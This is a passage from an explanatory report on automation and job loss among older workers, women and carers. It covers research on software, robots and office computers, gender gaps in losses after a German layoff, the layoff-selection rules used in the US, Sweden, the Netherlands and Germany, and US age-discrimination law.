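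The best-paid workers lost the most from labour-augmenting technology, which fits the pay and lost-skill explanations equally well. Kogan and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing differences in pay that came from age, sex, location, union membership or the employer's general pay level, and the best-paid still lost the most. But they did not hold length of service constant, so a worker who earned more than her peers because she was better at the job looks the same in these records as one who earned more because she had been there since 1985. The Dutch finding that recent hires had no detectable loss after automation also fits both explanations.

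### Software and pay after 50

Pay can also diverge by age among people who keep their jobs. *Twisting the Demand Curve* (Barth, Davis and colleagues, 2020) linked US firms' spending on software to the earnings of 11.6 million workers between 2002 and 2014. Most of the firms had at least 500 employees, and the software was the kind that firms treat as a long-term investment, such as a custom logistics system. The study compared each worker's earnings in the same job between years when the firm had more software per worker and years when it had less.

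Workers under 65 earned more when their firm had more software. The gain was largest for those aged 35 to 39 and shrank after 50, so a 55-year-old gained less than a 38-year-old. For workers aged 65 and over, the difference in pay was about zero or slightly negative.

Older workers probably fare worse because of the technology itself, not because they are worse placed to bargain for a share of the firm's gains. Barth and colleagues tested the bargaining explanation by looking at spending on other equipment, which also makes firms more productive. The pattern was reversed, with only workers over 45 gaining and the oldest gaining most. Weak bargaining power should have held older workers back in both cases.

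Barth and colleagues found that software raised pay most for people who earn well wherever they work. At firms in the middle of the pay range, a doubling of software per worker went with about 2% more pay for the highest-earning fifth and 0.5% for the lowest-earning fifth. This seems to clash with the patent study, but the two groups of high earners differ. Barth and colleagues rank people against the whole workforce, while Kogan and colleagues rank them against others in the same occupation and industry, so someone paid poorly for a manager could be a high earner in the first study and a low earner in the second.

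The software estimates also cover people only while they stay in a job. They include the raise a 58-year-old gets after learning the new system, but not what a colleague loses after the firm dismisses him. Because job loss explains most of what the best-paid workers lost in the patent study, the software estimates probably make the technology look better for experienced staff than it was.

Earlier findings on age also conflict. Barth and colleagues cite work from Germany and France in which new technology favoured younger workers, though the German work suggests that training may soften the effect. They also cite a US study of the 1980s and 1990s in which computers favoured younger workers among college graduates but experienced workers among those with only a high school diploma.

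### Longer spells without pay

An experienced worker may lose more from displacement, even without losing any skill, because finding another job takes longer. This mechanism predicts larger losses after displacement, but not who is displaced. It fits the Dutch evidence best, since workers over 50 left automating firms no more often than others but spent longer without work.

Long gaps in pay in the US earnings records give a rough check. About 3.3% of workers had no earnings from an employer for three years in a row during the five years after they were first observed. Labour-saving technology raised that share by 0.4 percentage points for workers aged 45 to 55 and by less than 0.1 points, which could easily be zero, for those aged 25 to 35. It also raised job loss more for the older group, by 1.5 points against 1.1, but the difference between the age groups was proportionally much larger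 for long gaps in pay.

Labour-augmenting technology is an exception, as it raised the share of workers with long gaps by about 0.5 points among those under 45 and only 0.2 points in the oldest group. The records don't show why, because they don't distinguish people who are looking for work from those who have gone back to college, started a business or given up looking.

### Retiring instead of retraining

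Workers near the end of their careers can also choose to retire. A person who plans to retire at 65 has less reason to learn a new system at 63 than at 50. Training that costs $6,000 and adds $2,000 a year to what she produces returns $30,000 by retirement if she trains at 50, but only $4,000 if she trains at 63. Employers can make the same calculation when they decide whom to train.

The spread of office computers gave economists a way to study this choice. In *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, Hudomiet and Willis (2021) used US surveys to estimate a "knowledge gap", the probability that a worker aged 50 to 69 did not use a computer in a job where one would have been useful. They judged usefulness by computer use among people in their forties in the same occupation. If 60% of bookkeepers in their forties used computers at work and 45% of older bookkeepers did,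 the gap would be 15 points.

The gap appeared first, and was largest, in highly skilled occupations in the 1980s and early 1990s. It appeared later and stayed smaller in less skilled occupations, and it had largely closed by the mid-2010s. The pay cuts and early exits that came with it were larger for women and for workers in the middle of the skill range.

Hudomiet and Willis's estimate of the gap rests on strong assumptions, including that everyone under 50 could use a computer whenever the job called for one. If people in their forties were also struggling, the true gap was wider. It is also unclear why the gap closed, because it would shrink if older workers learned to use computers or if those who hadn't learned retired.

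In 2003 the economist Leora Friedberg found that older workers who used computers stayed in work longer than those who did not. Her finding is compatible with that of Hudomiet and Willis, who looked at older workers as a group while many of them still did not use computers. Computers could have lengthened the careers of people who mastered them and shortened those of people who did not. People who already meant to retire soon also had little reason to learn, which may explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

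So technology can lead to retirement without a layoff. These retirements add to the number of older workers who leave, but how much they lose depends on what they have to live on. Barth and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which only men over 60 retired early after unusually large changes in production methods. Having a pension within reach could explain this, but these men also had the fewest years left to make retraining worthwhile.

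Benefit rules decide how close that pension is, and they probably also affect the choice to retrain. A 58-year-old has two years to recover the cost of training if she can retire at 60, and seven if she must wait until 65. Benefit rules also affect how job loss appears in the data. An American who loses a job at 56 must usually wait until 62 for Social Security retirement benefits and until 65 for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Without savings, she may have to take whatever work she can find, and the records will show a pay cut. In the Netherlands, where unemployment benefits last a long time, the loss showed up mostly as days without a job.

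## Did earlier automation fall on women and on workers with caring responsibilities?

Whether men or women lost more jobs to automation has depended on the technology, as have the differences by age. Industrial robots took over manual factory work, which men were more likely to do, while office computers took over clerical work, which women were more likely to do. No study of an automation wave appears to have measured caregiving directly. The closest evidence comes from Germany, where researchers followed parents and other workers after mass layoffs, whether or not technology had caused the layoffs.

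### Robots and factory work

Lerch (2025), in *From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs*, estimated that industrial robots reduced employment by 3.7 percentage points among US men and 1.6 points among women, narrowing the employment gap between them. Men's pay also fell more than women's. The employment estimates cover 1993 to 2014, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (2025). Lerch combined figures on the number of robots in each industry with census data on local jobs, and compared areas whose industries used many robots with areas whose industries used few. Industries with a lot of physical work adopted the most robots.

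Most of the difference between the sexes arose outside manufacturing. When factory workers lose their jobs, they spend less locally, and nearby restaurants and shops then need fewer staff. A waiter can lose his job because of automation this way even if his employer has automated nothing. The fall in men's employment therefore does not reliably show whom the automating firms dismissed.

The size of the loss also depends on the years studied. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, made a similar comparison of US areas from 2004 to 2016 and found no overall fall in employment where robots spread. Employment fell at first, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had found in earlier work, and then rose. Among people aged 55 to 64, it rose over the whole period. Car makers and related firms installed 81% of the new robots in those years, so comparisons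 of this kind largely describe areas that make cars.

### Computers and office work

In 1980, women were much more likely than men to hold jobs that computers could take over. Cortés, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Automation and Gender*, scored each occupation with a standard formula:

routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract).

The three terms are ratings of an occupation's tasks from a 1977 US government dictionary. Manual tasks, such as driving, need physical coordination, and abstract tasks involve planning, managing or mathematics. If a filing clerk's job rates 8 for routine tasks and 2 for both manual and abstract tasks, its score is ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2, or about 0.7. If a truck driver's job rates 8 for manual tasks and 2 for both routine and abstract tasks, its score is about −2.1.

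Cortés and colleagues counted the top third of jobs on this scale as routine. In 1980, 44% of working women held one, compared with 26% of working men. Women's routine jobs were mainly clerical, and men's were mainly in production and crafts.

The researchers then compared 722 local labour markets between 1980 and 2017. Areas that began a decade with more routine jobs had more work that computers could take over, but they might also have differed in other ways that affected women's careers. The researchers therefore used only the part of the difference in routine jobs that could be predicted from each area's industries in 1950, long before the personal computer.

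In the more exposed areas, women left routine jobs faster than men. They were almost twice as likely as men to move into professional and technical occupations, while men more often moved into low-skilled work such as transport and construction. More men and women also left the labor force. This effect was slightly larger for women, though the difference could be due to chance. Men's and women's occupations became more alike faster in these areas than elsewhere, which had not happened between 1950 and 1980, before office computers spread.

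Over a longer period, office and production work both shrank a great deal as shares of employment. *Occupations by gender*, a brief from the American Institute for Boys and Men, reports that among employed people aged 25 to 54, office work fell from almost a third of women's jobs in 1968 to about 14% in 2024. Over the same period, production work fell from 20% to 7% of men's jobs and from 17% to 3% of women's, so women also lost jobs as factories declined. Automation was only one cause. Cortés and colleagues point out that women left clerical work faster than its routine content would predict, which suggests that some left because better jobs had opened to them.

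### Why some women moved up and others did not

Computers made routine work cheaper, which raised demand for the work that goes with it, such as analysing results, managing projects and dealing with clients. Cortés and colleagues argue that women were well placed to take these jobs. On average, women do better on tests of social skills, and girls get better grades at school, which makes college easier for them.

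But most of these jobs required a degree. The share of people aged 25 to 34 who had finished college rose more in areas with many routine jobs, and it rose most among women. Cortés and colleagues also cite a study by Chuan and Zhang, who found that the decline of routine work reduced opportunities more for women without degrees than for men without degrees. Chuan and Zhang think this is a key reason women's college enrolment grew faster than men's. Going to college in response to the loss of typing jobs would have been much harder for a 45-year-old typist with a family to support than for a 19-year-old.

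Occupations changed somewhat more among people starting their careers than within generations already at work. Some established workers changed occupation, but the census figures follow age groups, not individuals, so they don't show what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. Belbase and Chen's figures on older workers have the same limitation. There is good evidence that women as a group adapted to computers better than men did. But Hudomiet and Willis found larger pay cuts and more early exits among women over 50 than among men. Many older telephone operators had similarly left paid work when exchanges became automatic.

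Computers also seem to have narrowed the gender pay gap. Cortés and colleagues cite Beaudry and Lewis, who found that the gap shrank faster in US cities that adopted personal computers sooner. But the gap is measured only among people in work, so if the lowest-paid female clerks stop working, the average pay of the remaining women rises and the gap narrows without any of them earning more.

### German men and women who lost similar jobs

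None of these studies of automation distinguishes carers from other workers, but Germany's social security records make it possible to study parents separately. *The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses after Job Displacement* (Illing, Schmieder and Trenkle, 2023) uses these records to follow 48,849 men and 31,806 women who lost their jobs between 2002 and 2012 in mass layoffs, in which a workplace closed or lost more than 30% of its staff within a year. The workers were aged 24 to 50, had been with their employer for at least two years, and were married to someone in the labour force.

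The researchers matched each of these workers with a similar person of the same sex who had not lost a job, and compared how their earnings changed. By this measure, men and women both lost roughly a quarter of their earnings over the first four years. But the women had earned less before the layoff, about €26,600 a year compared with about €36,700 for the men. A third of the women's working days had been part-time, compared with almost none of the men's.

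To make the two groups comparable, the researchers gave more weight to women whose jobs resembled men's. They estimated the probability *p* that a person with a given pay, working pattern, industry, age and other characteristics was a man, and weighted each woman by *p*/(1 − *p*). A woman with a *p* of 0.8 counted as four women, and one with a *p* of 0.2 counted as a quarter of one. After this adjustment, the women had mostly worked full-time and had earned slightly more than the men.

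The table shows the average change over the first four years after the layoff, compared with similar workers who kept their jobs.

| Change after the layoff | Men | All women | Women from jobs like the men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | −26% | −24% | −35% |
| Daily pay while in work | −18% | −23% | −28% |
| Daily pay, full-time before and after | −9% | −8% | −12% |
| Days worked per year | −68 | −59 | −75 |
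| Days worked full-time | −76 | −44 | −99 |
| Days in part-time jobs | 0 | −34 | +11 |
| Days in mini-jobs | +1 | +15 | +6 |

After a layoff, women lost about 9 percentage points more of their earnings than men who had held similar jobs, making their loss about 35% larger. The gap grew from about 5 points just after the layoff to about 15 points by the fifth year, and it remained when the researchers averaged over ten years. It was nearly as large, at 8.6 points, between men and women who lost jobs at the same workplace, so it did not arise simply because women worked for employers whose collapse did more damage.

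The typical woman in the sample did not lose a larger share of her earnings than the typical man, because she had less to lose. The women who did lose more were those who had reached better-paid, full-time jobs.

The 35% figure applies to married people. When Illing and colleagues added people outside identified couples, the gap between women's and men's losses fell from 9.2 points to 4.8, which would make women's losses about 17% larger. The couples also tended to come from older and more conservative households, because the researchers could identify a couple only if one partner had changed surname on marriage.

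### Part-time work, pay and job search

Time out of work explains little of the gap. Women from comparable jobs worked only about 7 fewer days a year than men after the layoff. They worked 23 fewer days in full-time jobs, but made up most of the difference with part-time work and mini-jobs, which are exempt from social security contributions and had pay capped at about €400 a month for most of this period. Hardly any of the men moved from full-time work into these jobs.

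The evidence is less clear on how much of the loss in pay came from shorter hours. The extra fall in women's daily pay was about 12% among all workers but only 4% among those with full-time jobs both before and after the layoff, which suggests that hours account for most of it. Yet when Illing and colleagues divided the gap among its possible causes, moves into part-time work and mini-jobs explained only 12% of it. The first estimate of the role of hours may be too high, because women who found another full-time job may have been the ones with the best prospects. The second measures the effect of each move by the pay cuts of men who made the same move, and few men did.

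Women who stayed in full-time work also lost more than men. The largest measurable reason was that women moved to employers that pay everybody less, which explained about 18% of the gap in full-time pay. All the job changes the researchers could measure together explained 22%. The records don't give exact hours, and Illing and colleagues describe part-time work as less than 25 hours a week, so a woman who went from 40 hours to 30 might still have counted as full-time, and her shorter week would have looked like a lower wage.

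About 70% of the displaced workers had registered as job seekers, and many had told a caseworker what kind of job they wanted. Among the men, 98% wanted only full-time work. The share was 11 percentage points lower among women from comparable jobs, and 26 points lower among mothers of children aged 15 or under than among fathers.

Unemployed Germans answered a separate survey by text message between 2017 and 2019. Men spent 94 minutes a day looking for work, and comparable women spent about 9 minutes less. The women also applied for jobs with slightly lower pay relative to their previous wage. These were different people from those in the layoff records, so the survey shows only that the pattern is common among unemployed Germans.

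Commuting distance seems to have mattered less than hours. Women overall took jobs closer to home after a layoff, and their commutes shortened by about 9 kilometres compared with men's. But this difference disappeared between women and men who had held comparable jobs, and commuting explained almost none of women's extra loss in pay. Mothers of young children seem to have shortened their commutes considerably, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Mothers were also 7 percentage points less likely than comparable fathers to look for work over a wide area. The study measures commutes in a straight line between the centres of two municipalities, so it misses moves within a municipality, such as when a parent leaves a job across the city for one near the nursery.

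### Mothers and fathers

Mothers of very young children lost by far the most, about 60% of their previous earnings. Losses were much smaller for mothers whose youngest child was three or older, and the gap between mothers and fathers had largely closed by the time the youngest child was a teenager. German children start kindergarten at about three. Mothers whose youngest child was under three lost a great deal of full-time work without gaining much part-time work, while mothers of older children were more likely to move from full-time to part-time work.

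Fathers of young children returned to work sooner than other men and took smaller pay cuts. Illing and colleagues suggest that children make income more valuable to a parent, which is a reason to search harder for work, but also make time at home more valuable. The first effect seems to have been stronger for fathers and the second for mothers. This may be partly because the men in the sample had earned about 70% of their household's income before the layoff, although the researchers found that a worker's share of household income made little difference by itself.

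The 60% figure describes a small group. Only 3% of the displaced women, or about 1,000 people, had a child under seven, and fewer still had a child under three. Among all parents of children under 16, the differences were much smaller. Fathers lost about 1 point less than childless men, and mothers about 1 point more than childless women. Women recorded as childless still lost nearly 4 points more than childless men, but some of them were probably mothers, because the records show only births while a woman was employed.

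### Choice, childcare or discrimination

Illing and colleagues conclude that at least part of the gap comes from labour supply, meaning the work women look for and accept. Their main evidence is that after the layoff, many women who had worked full-time no longer limited their search to full-time jobs, while fathers wanted much the same work as other men.

But the preference a woman gives a caseworker may reflect what she thinks she can manage. A mother whose nursery closes at one o'clock will ask for part-time work, and so may a mother who expects employers to turn her down for anything else. Both would count as labour supply in this study. Stated preferences also explained some of the pay gap, but less than job changes did, although the researchers note that these preferences are a rough measure.

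The researchers can't rule out discrimination, because they have no record of which applications employers rejected. The sharp change at age three is what one would expect if childcare were the obstacle, but employers could also be warier of hiring the mother of a baby than the mother of a schoolchild. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see how employers respond to applicants who differ only in whether they have children.

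### People who care for adults

There is no comparable evidence for people who care for adults. The German study had no data on workers' sick or elderly relatives. Nobody in its sample was over 50 in the year before the layoff, but Americans are most likely to give eldercare between 55 and 64.

Some of the German findings could plausibly apply to workers who give eldercare. Most Americans who give eldercare help someone who lives elsewhere, so a new job may have to be within reach of two homes. A son who takes his father to dialysis three mornings a week can't easily accept a job with fixed shifts. If the only flexible work he can find is part-time, he may lose income much as the German mothers did.

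But the result could be different for eldercare. The German mothers' losses shrank as their children grew, while an elderly parent usually needs more help over time. Most American eldercare providers don't give care every day, so the average effect could be small even if the effect on daily carers were large. Eldercare providers also tend to be older, so comparing them with all other displaced workers would mix up the effects of caring and age.

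### Losses after a layoff and the choice of whom to lay off

The German study starts with people who had already lost their jobs, so it measures the effects of a layoff, not who is likely to be laid off. Illing and colleagues checked whether men or women had left before the mass layoffs and found that men's and women's employment at these workplaces changed almost identically before and during the cuts. This suggests that employers didn't single out women, but the check doesn't separate parents from other workers. Complete closures can't show whether employers single out particular groups either, because everyone loses their job.

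Among the displaced workers, 12% of the men had a child under seven, compared with 3% of the women. This is probably because few mothers of young children could have entered the sample, not because employers spared them. The researchers left out people who had recently worked only in mini-jobs, people with less than two years at their employer, and people who left to take parental leave.

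## Who is chosen when an employer cuts jobs?

German layoff records show how much parents lost after a dismissal, but not how employers decide whom to dismiss. Some countries, including the United States, Britain and Denmark, leave most of that decision to the employer. Their laws forbid certain grounds, such as race or pregnancy, but set no order of dismissal, according to *Seniority rules, worker mobility and wages* (Böckerman, Skedinger and Uusitalo, 2015). Employers there can set their own order unless a union contract does.

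Suppose the invented insurance firm must dismiss one of four claims processors who do the same work.

| Processor | Age | Years at the firm | Children at home | Pay | Latest rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 3 | 0 | $52,000 | 4 |
| B | 56 | 27 | 0 | $71,000 | 3 |
| C | 38 | 7 | 2 | $55,000 | 2 |
| D | 29 | 5 | 0 | $48,000 | 4 |

Suppose a firm must dismiss one of four workers, A, B, C and D. If it dismisses the most recent hire, it chooses A, who joined three years ago after losing another job. If it dismisses the highest-paid worker, it chooses B. If it dismisses the worker with the lowest performance rating, it chooses C, who missed several weeks of the year to care for a sick child. German employers must consider age, length of service, dependants and disability when they cut jobs. If the firm gave each worker one point per year of age, one per year of service and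 four per child, and dismissed the person with the fewest points, it would choose D.

### Whom each rule tends to remove

When an employer eliminates whole positions, who loses work depends on who held those positions. Automation often leads to cuts of this kind because software takes over particular tasks, and the employer then eliminates the jobs made up of them. Cutting by position does not inherently target any age group, as shown by the example of the invented firm choosing between claims and sales.

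Last in, first out protects people with long service, most of whom are older. It gives little protection to an older worker who has recently changed employers, so someone displaced at 56 is among the first to lose their job if the next employer makes cuts. It can also harm carers, because a woman who spent six years at home with her children and came back at 40 has less service than a colleague of the same age who never left.

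Performance ratings depend on who does the rating and what it covers. A manager who counts output per year will mark down a carer who was absent for part of the year, unless the manager adjusts for the absence. In April 2026 guidance on layoffs that follow automation, the law firm Fox Rothschild advises employers to check whether people who took leave or asked for accommodations are overrepresented on the layoff list. It also warns against subjective criteria such as "attitude".

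Employers who choose whom to cut by pay tend to remove older workers where pay rises with age or service. But the patent study found little sign that US employers did this when labour-saving technology arrived. The effect on carers depends on how the firm measures cost. A carer who works part-time looks cheap on a list of annual salaries, but expensive if the firm divides the cost of her training and software licences by the hours she works.

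Fox Rothschild's list of common selection criteria includes the skills a job will need after automation. One version is "AI fluency", which can mean using generative AI frequently and understanding well what it can do. An employer can reasonably ask this of a processor whose job is now to check the output of an AI tool. In *The new frontier of age discrimination*, the employment lawyer Heller (2026) objects that people acquire the skill through practice and their employer's support. If an employer trains its younger staff first and then dismisses people for lacking fluency, its own training decisions caused the gap.

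An employer may favour younger workers without any prejudice, because it has less time to recoup the cost of training someone near retirement. If older workers catch up with AI tools, as many seem to have done with office computers, an employer that selects on fluency soon after a tool arrives may dismiss people who would have learned to use it. Testing fluency by counting how often people use the tool would favour enthusiasts, whereas asking them to find its mistakes might favour a claims processor with 20 years' experience of unusual cases.

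Workers choose whether to accept a voluntary buyout, but the employer influences who leaves by setting the terms. If the invented firm offered two weeks' pay for each year of service, B would get about $74,000 and D about $9,200. B may also be close to a pension. An offer based on service will therefore probably attract older staff, including some who would have preferred to stay but expect compulsory cuts to follow. It may also attract people who can easily find work elsewhere, whom the employer would rather keep. A carer might accept because the money would allow them to spend time at home, and then find it hard to return to work. The records may show all of these people as having left voluntarily.

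### Position, tenure and ratings in 327 US workplaces

Kalev (2014), in *How You Downsize Is Who You Downsize*, tested some of these rules at 327 private US workplaces that had cut more than a tenth of their staff at once. In a 2002 survey, a manager at each workplace, usually from human resources, reported when the layoff took place, how the firm chose whom to lay off and whether a lawyer reviewed the plan. Kalev matched the answers to employers' annual federal filings from 1971 to 2002, which give the sex and race of their managers. The earliest layoffs were in 1980.

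Workplaces most often chose whom to lay off by position (43%), followed by performance ratings (37%) and length of service (30%). Some combined these rules. Kalev compared each workplace's managers before the layoff with those in the two years after it, adjusting for national trends and other changes such as mergers and outside hiring.

The table shows the estimated effect of a position-based layoff on a workplace with an average mix of managers.

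| Share of managers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 70.7% | 77% |
| White women | 20% | 15% |
| Black men and women | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Layoffs by tenure reduced white women's share of managers by a similar amount but had no detectable effect on Black managers' share. The mix of managers hardly changed after layoffs based on performance ratings.

Kalev attributes the losses to where women and Black managers worked, which was more often in support functions such as human resources and community outreach. Women also had shorter service, partly because of family responsibilities. One manager said the women had suitable skills for their jobs, but "it wasn't the group that we kept".

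The result for ratings is more surprising, because layoffs based on them should have made management less diverse. Kalev cites studies in which white male raters gave women, and especially members of minorities, lower scores than white men who performed equally well. Kalev's explanation is that executives are more accountable for decisions about individuals. They can present the loss of a whole department as a business necessity, but a decision about a named person is easier to trace to whoever made it, who may have to defend it.

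The losses of white women and Black managers were smaller where the employer had its own legal department, which almost always reviewed the layoff plan. With this review, position-based layoffs no longer reduced the share of Black managers. Tenure-based layoffs no longer reduced the share of white women, but position-based layoffs still did. Review by an outside lawyer made no detectable difference, perhaps because outside lawyers are more reluctant to challenge a client's plan. Workplaces that had previously faced discrimination charges or government compliance reviews also kept more of their white women managers.

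Kalev's 2010 interviews for the study, at other workplaces, suggest that lawyers prompted executives to consider who would lose their jobs. All eight executives who had made cuts without a lawyer described the process as a technical matter of job functions. In 22 of the 24 layoffs with a lawyer, executives described checking the effect on women or minorities. One, who was cutting 26 engineering posts, wanted to avoid "just automatically wiping out every female we hired in the last five years". These employers already had affirmative action plans or diversity staff, so they were probably more alert to the issue than most.

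The legal results also cast some doubt on the benefit of ratings. In workplaces without a legal department, layoffs based on ratings did no better than layoffs without a formal rule. Scrutiny of the layoff list may have mattered more than the ratings.

Kalev had data on the mix of managers but not on who was dismissed, so some of the change may come from resignations or from hiring after the layoff. The survey also relied on managers' memories of events up to 22 years earlier, and it did not cover age or caregiving.

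### Sweden: last in, first out, with exceptions

Since 1974, Swedish law has required employers to dismiss workers in reverse order of seniority. If two people have equal service, the younger is dismissed first. The employer applies the rule separately within each workplace, and usually separately to manual and office staff. It can also consider whether a worker is competent to do the remaining jobs.

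Employers and unions can agree on a different order of layoffs. In a survey of 200 firms that had recently cut production, they had done so in half of the cases involving office staff but rarely for manual workers. The seniority rule therefore protects long-serving manual workers more reliably than long-serving office staff.

Böckerman and colleagues used payroll records from 150 companies that operated in both Sweden and Finland between 2000 and 2011 to test whether Sweden's rule on the order of dismissal changes who leaves. Finnish law sets no such order, though the engineering industry's union contract lists length of service and number of dependent children as possible considerations, after skills. Comparing units of the same company in the two countries helps separate the rule's effect from differences between businesses.

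*Seniority Rules, Worker Mobility and Wages* (Böckerman, Skedinger and Uusitalo, 2018) found that Finnish staff aged 50 to 64 were 1.4 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than those aged 30 to 49. In Sweden they were 1.4 points less likely to leave. Different pension rules, among other things, could explain this gap, although it remained when the researchers left out people over 60.

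The clearer evidence comes from company units that had shrunk by more than a fifth in a year, where Sweden's seniority rule should matter most. In Sweden, the longer people had served relative to their colleagues, the less likely they were to leave. In Finland, the most senior workers were more likely to leave than those in the middle. Stable and growing units showed no detectable difference between the countries. A pattern similar to that in shrinking units appeared among low-paid workers but not high-paid workers. The records count resignations and retirements as well as layoffs, and with only two countries, Böckerman and colleagues can't rule out that other national differences explain the results.

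A change to the Swedish rule provides a second test. From 2001, firms with ten or fewer employees could exempt two workers of their choice from the order of dismissal. *Last in, first out* (von Below and Skogman Thoursie, 2008) compared firms with ten employees and firms with eleven, using records for 1999 to 2002, and found no general effect on hiring or departures. Departures of older workers seemed to rise slightly, but this result depended on how the researchers calculated the margin of error. One interpretation is that small firms had already found ways around the rule.

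*Last in, first out* (von Below and Thoursie, 2010), the published version, used data from 1996 to 2005 and did find that hires and departures both rose by 5% in small firms relative to large ones, leaving total employment unchanged. This suggests that strict seniority rules slightly slow both hiring and dismissal. Since 2022, Swedish employers of any size have been able to exempt three workers from these rules.

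There is less evidence that protecting senior staff makes employers unwilling to hire older people. New hires have no seniority, so a seniority rule gives employers little reason to avoid a 58-year-old applicant, at least at first. In the 2015 version of the Sweden–Finland study, Böckerman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two countries in the ages of new hires.

### The Netherlands: spreading the cuts by age

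The Netherlands also used last in, first out until 2006, when it adopted a rule meant to spread dismissals more evenly. Employers now divide staff in interchangeable jobs into five age bands: 15 to 25, 25 to 35, 35 to 45, 45 to 55, and 55 and over. Each band's share of the cuts must match its share of the group, so that the age profile stays roughly the same. Within each band, the most recent recruits still lose their jobs first, according to *Age balance principle in collective redundancies* (2006) from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

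The rule applies only among people in interchangeable jobs, so it doesn't affect an employer's choice of which work to automate. The invented firm could follow it exactly and still lose more of its older workers by automating claims.

A simulation using Dutch labour-inspection records from 1993 to 2002 compares the old rule, last in, first out, with the new age bands. Employers dismissed 2.4% of workers aged 55 and over in an average year, but would have dismissed 1.2% if they had always followed the old rule. They were evidently dismissing many older workers outside it, for example on grounds other than a lack of work. Under age bands, the rate for this group would be 2.1% if employers followed them strictly, and 3.3% if dismissals outside the rule continued as before. For workers aged 15 to 24, the bands would lower the rate from 4.4% to between 3.5% and 3.9%.

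Early reports matched the prediction for older staff. Eurofound's *Older employees prone to dismissal under age balance principle* (2006) reported that more of them were losing their jobs, but gave no figures. The Dutch labour ministry's count of dismissal permits for the year, *Ontslagstatistiek* (2007), shows that employers obtained permits for 1.2% of permanent staff aged 55 to 64, compared with 0.4% of those aged 15 to 24. These include dismissals for long-term illness, which are more common at older ages. Counting only dismissals for business reasons, the rates were about 0.8% and 0.3%. The gap can't be attributed to the new rule, because the report gives no comparable figures by age for earlier years and permits accounted for only about half of involuntary dismissals of permanent staff.

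The study of Dutch firms that automated between 2000 and 2016 found that workers over 50 were no more likely to leave than younger colleagues. That finding comes mostly from years when the law required employers to spread dismissals across ages. Older workers might have been more likely to leave the same firms under a different rule.

Choosing by age band also disregards personal circumstances, so a parent of three is in the same position as a single colleague of the same age and service. Early in the year, the legal news site Mondaq (2026) described plans that would give Dutch employers more flexibility to consider such circumstances.

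### Germany: who needs the job most

German law comes closest to making employers consider who would suffer most from dismissal. Under the rules summarised in Eurofound's *Germany*, an employer must first look for another post that the worker could fill, with further training if necessary. If dismissals are still needed, it must compare people in similar jobs by length of service, age, family responsibilities and severe disability. Employers often assign points for each of these, as in the example of the four processors.

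This approach uses the criteria to protect the people a layoff would harm most, so it matters whether the criteria predict harm. Kind's *A Level Playing Field* used German survey data from 1991 to 2010 to estimate how each characteristic related to people's chances of finding another job and to their pay in that job, and derived weights from the results. The points for age and service could then reflect how much each worsens a displaced worker's prospects. The paper offers a method for setting the points but does not measure whom German employers dismissed.

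Only people whom the worker is legally obliged to support count as family responsibilities here, so the criterion measures financial dependence better than care. A father who pays maintenance for two children he sees at weekends can earn points for them, while a woman who looks after an elderly neighbour every day earns none.

This system puts young workers at a disadvantage, because they usually have shorter service and fewer dependants. To limit this, employers may group staff by age and select people within each group, much as in the Netherlands. Germany's Federal Labour Court accepted this in December 2011, but only where the grouping preserves the existing age structure, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The system is meant to rank people by need, but employers can also exempt individual top performers whom they have a legitimate interest in keeping, according to Ius Laboris,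 an alliance of employment law firms.

In December 2022 the same court held that employers may also count age against a worker who will qualify for a full state pension within two years of leaving (Simmons & Simmons, *Age as ambivalent criterion in social selection*, 2023). A 64-year-old with a pension due soon may therefore be easier to dismiss than a 57-year-old. This reasoning depends on the pension adequately replacing the wage, which is less likely for a woman who spent years working part-time to care for her family.

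### Layoffs that employers attributed to AI

US employers announced 83,387 job cuts in April 2026 and attributed 21,490 of them, about 26%, to AI, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Heller cites. For the second month in a row, AI was the most common reason given. These figures count announced cuts and rely on employers' own explanations. They don't show how old the selected workers were, whether they were carers, or how employers chose them.

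Heller describes a pattern in which a company eliminates an older employee's job and gives part of the work to an AI tool and the rest to a younger employee who uses it. This could happen without anyone considering age, for example if the company keeps the cheaper of two employees. Heller supports this concern with court cases about earlier technologies, but does not count how often the pattern has occurred in AI layoffs. Heller also warns that employers could misuse "AI fluency" as a criterion.

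In the one measurement Heller cites, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reported in 2024 that workers over 40 made up a shrinking share of the US high-tech workforce between 2014 and 2022. Age also featured in a larger share of discrimination charges from tech workers than from workers in other sectors. But the period ended just as generative AI tools were becoming widely available. The share of older workers can also fall because companies hire many young people, and a charge is an accusation that doesn't establish discrimination.

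Better evidence on age exists in the lists that employers must give workers when asking them to waive age claims in a group layoff. Employers must disclose their selection criteria along with the ages, as Fox Rothschild notes, but they don't have to file the lists with a public agency. Researchers who collected enough lists could compare how different selection rules affected each age group. They couldn't do this for carers, because the lists don't record caring responsibilities.

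## How does a US court test a layoff for age bias?

US employers can choose the order in which they lay people off, but they can't select people because they are old. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over at firms with at least 20 staff. A protected worker who is laid off can claim disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent, disparate impact, which doesn't, or both. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* that employers may favour older staff over younger ones, so a 30-year-old laid off under a last in, first out rule can't sue under the Act.

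### Proving that age was the reason

Employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for being old, so courts let workers prove intent indirectly. The worker first shows that she was 40 or over, could do the job, and lost it in circumstances that suggest age bias, such as the employer keeping a much younger colleague in the same role. The employer must then give another reason, such as a poor rating. If she persuades the jury that this reason is false, the jury may but need not infer that the real reason was age. In a layoff, the employer already has a good and often true explanation for cutting jobs, so the dispute is about why it chose her.

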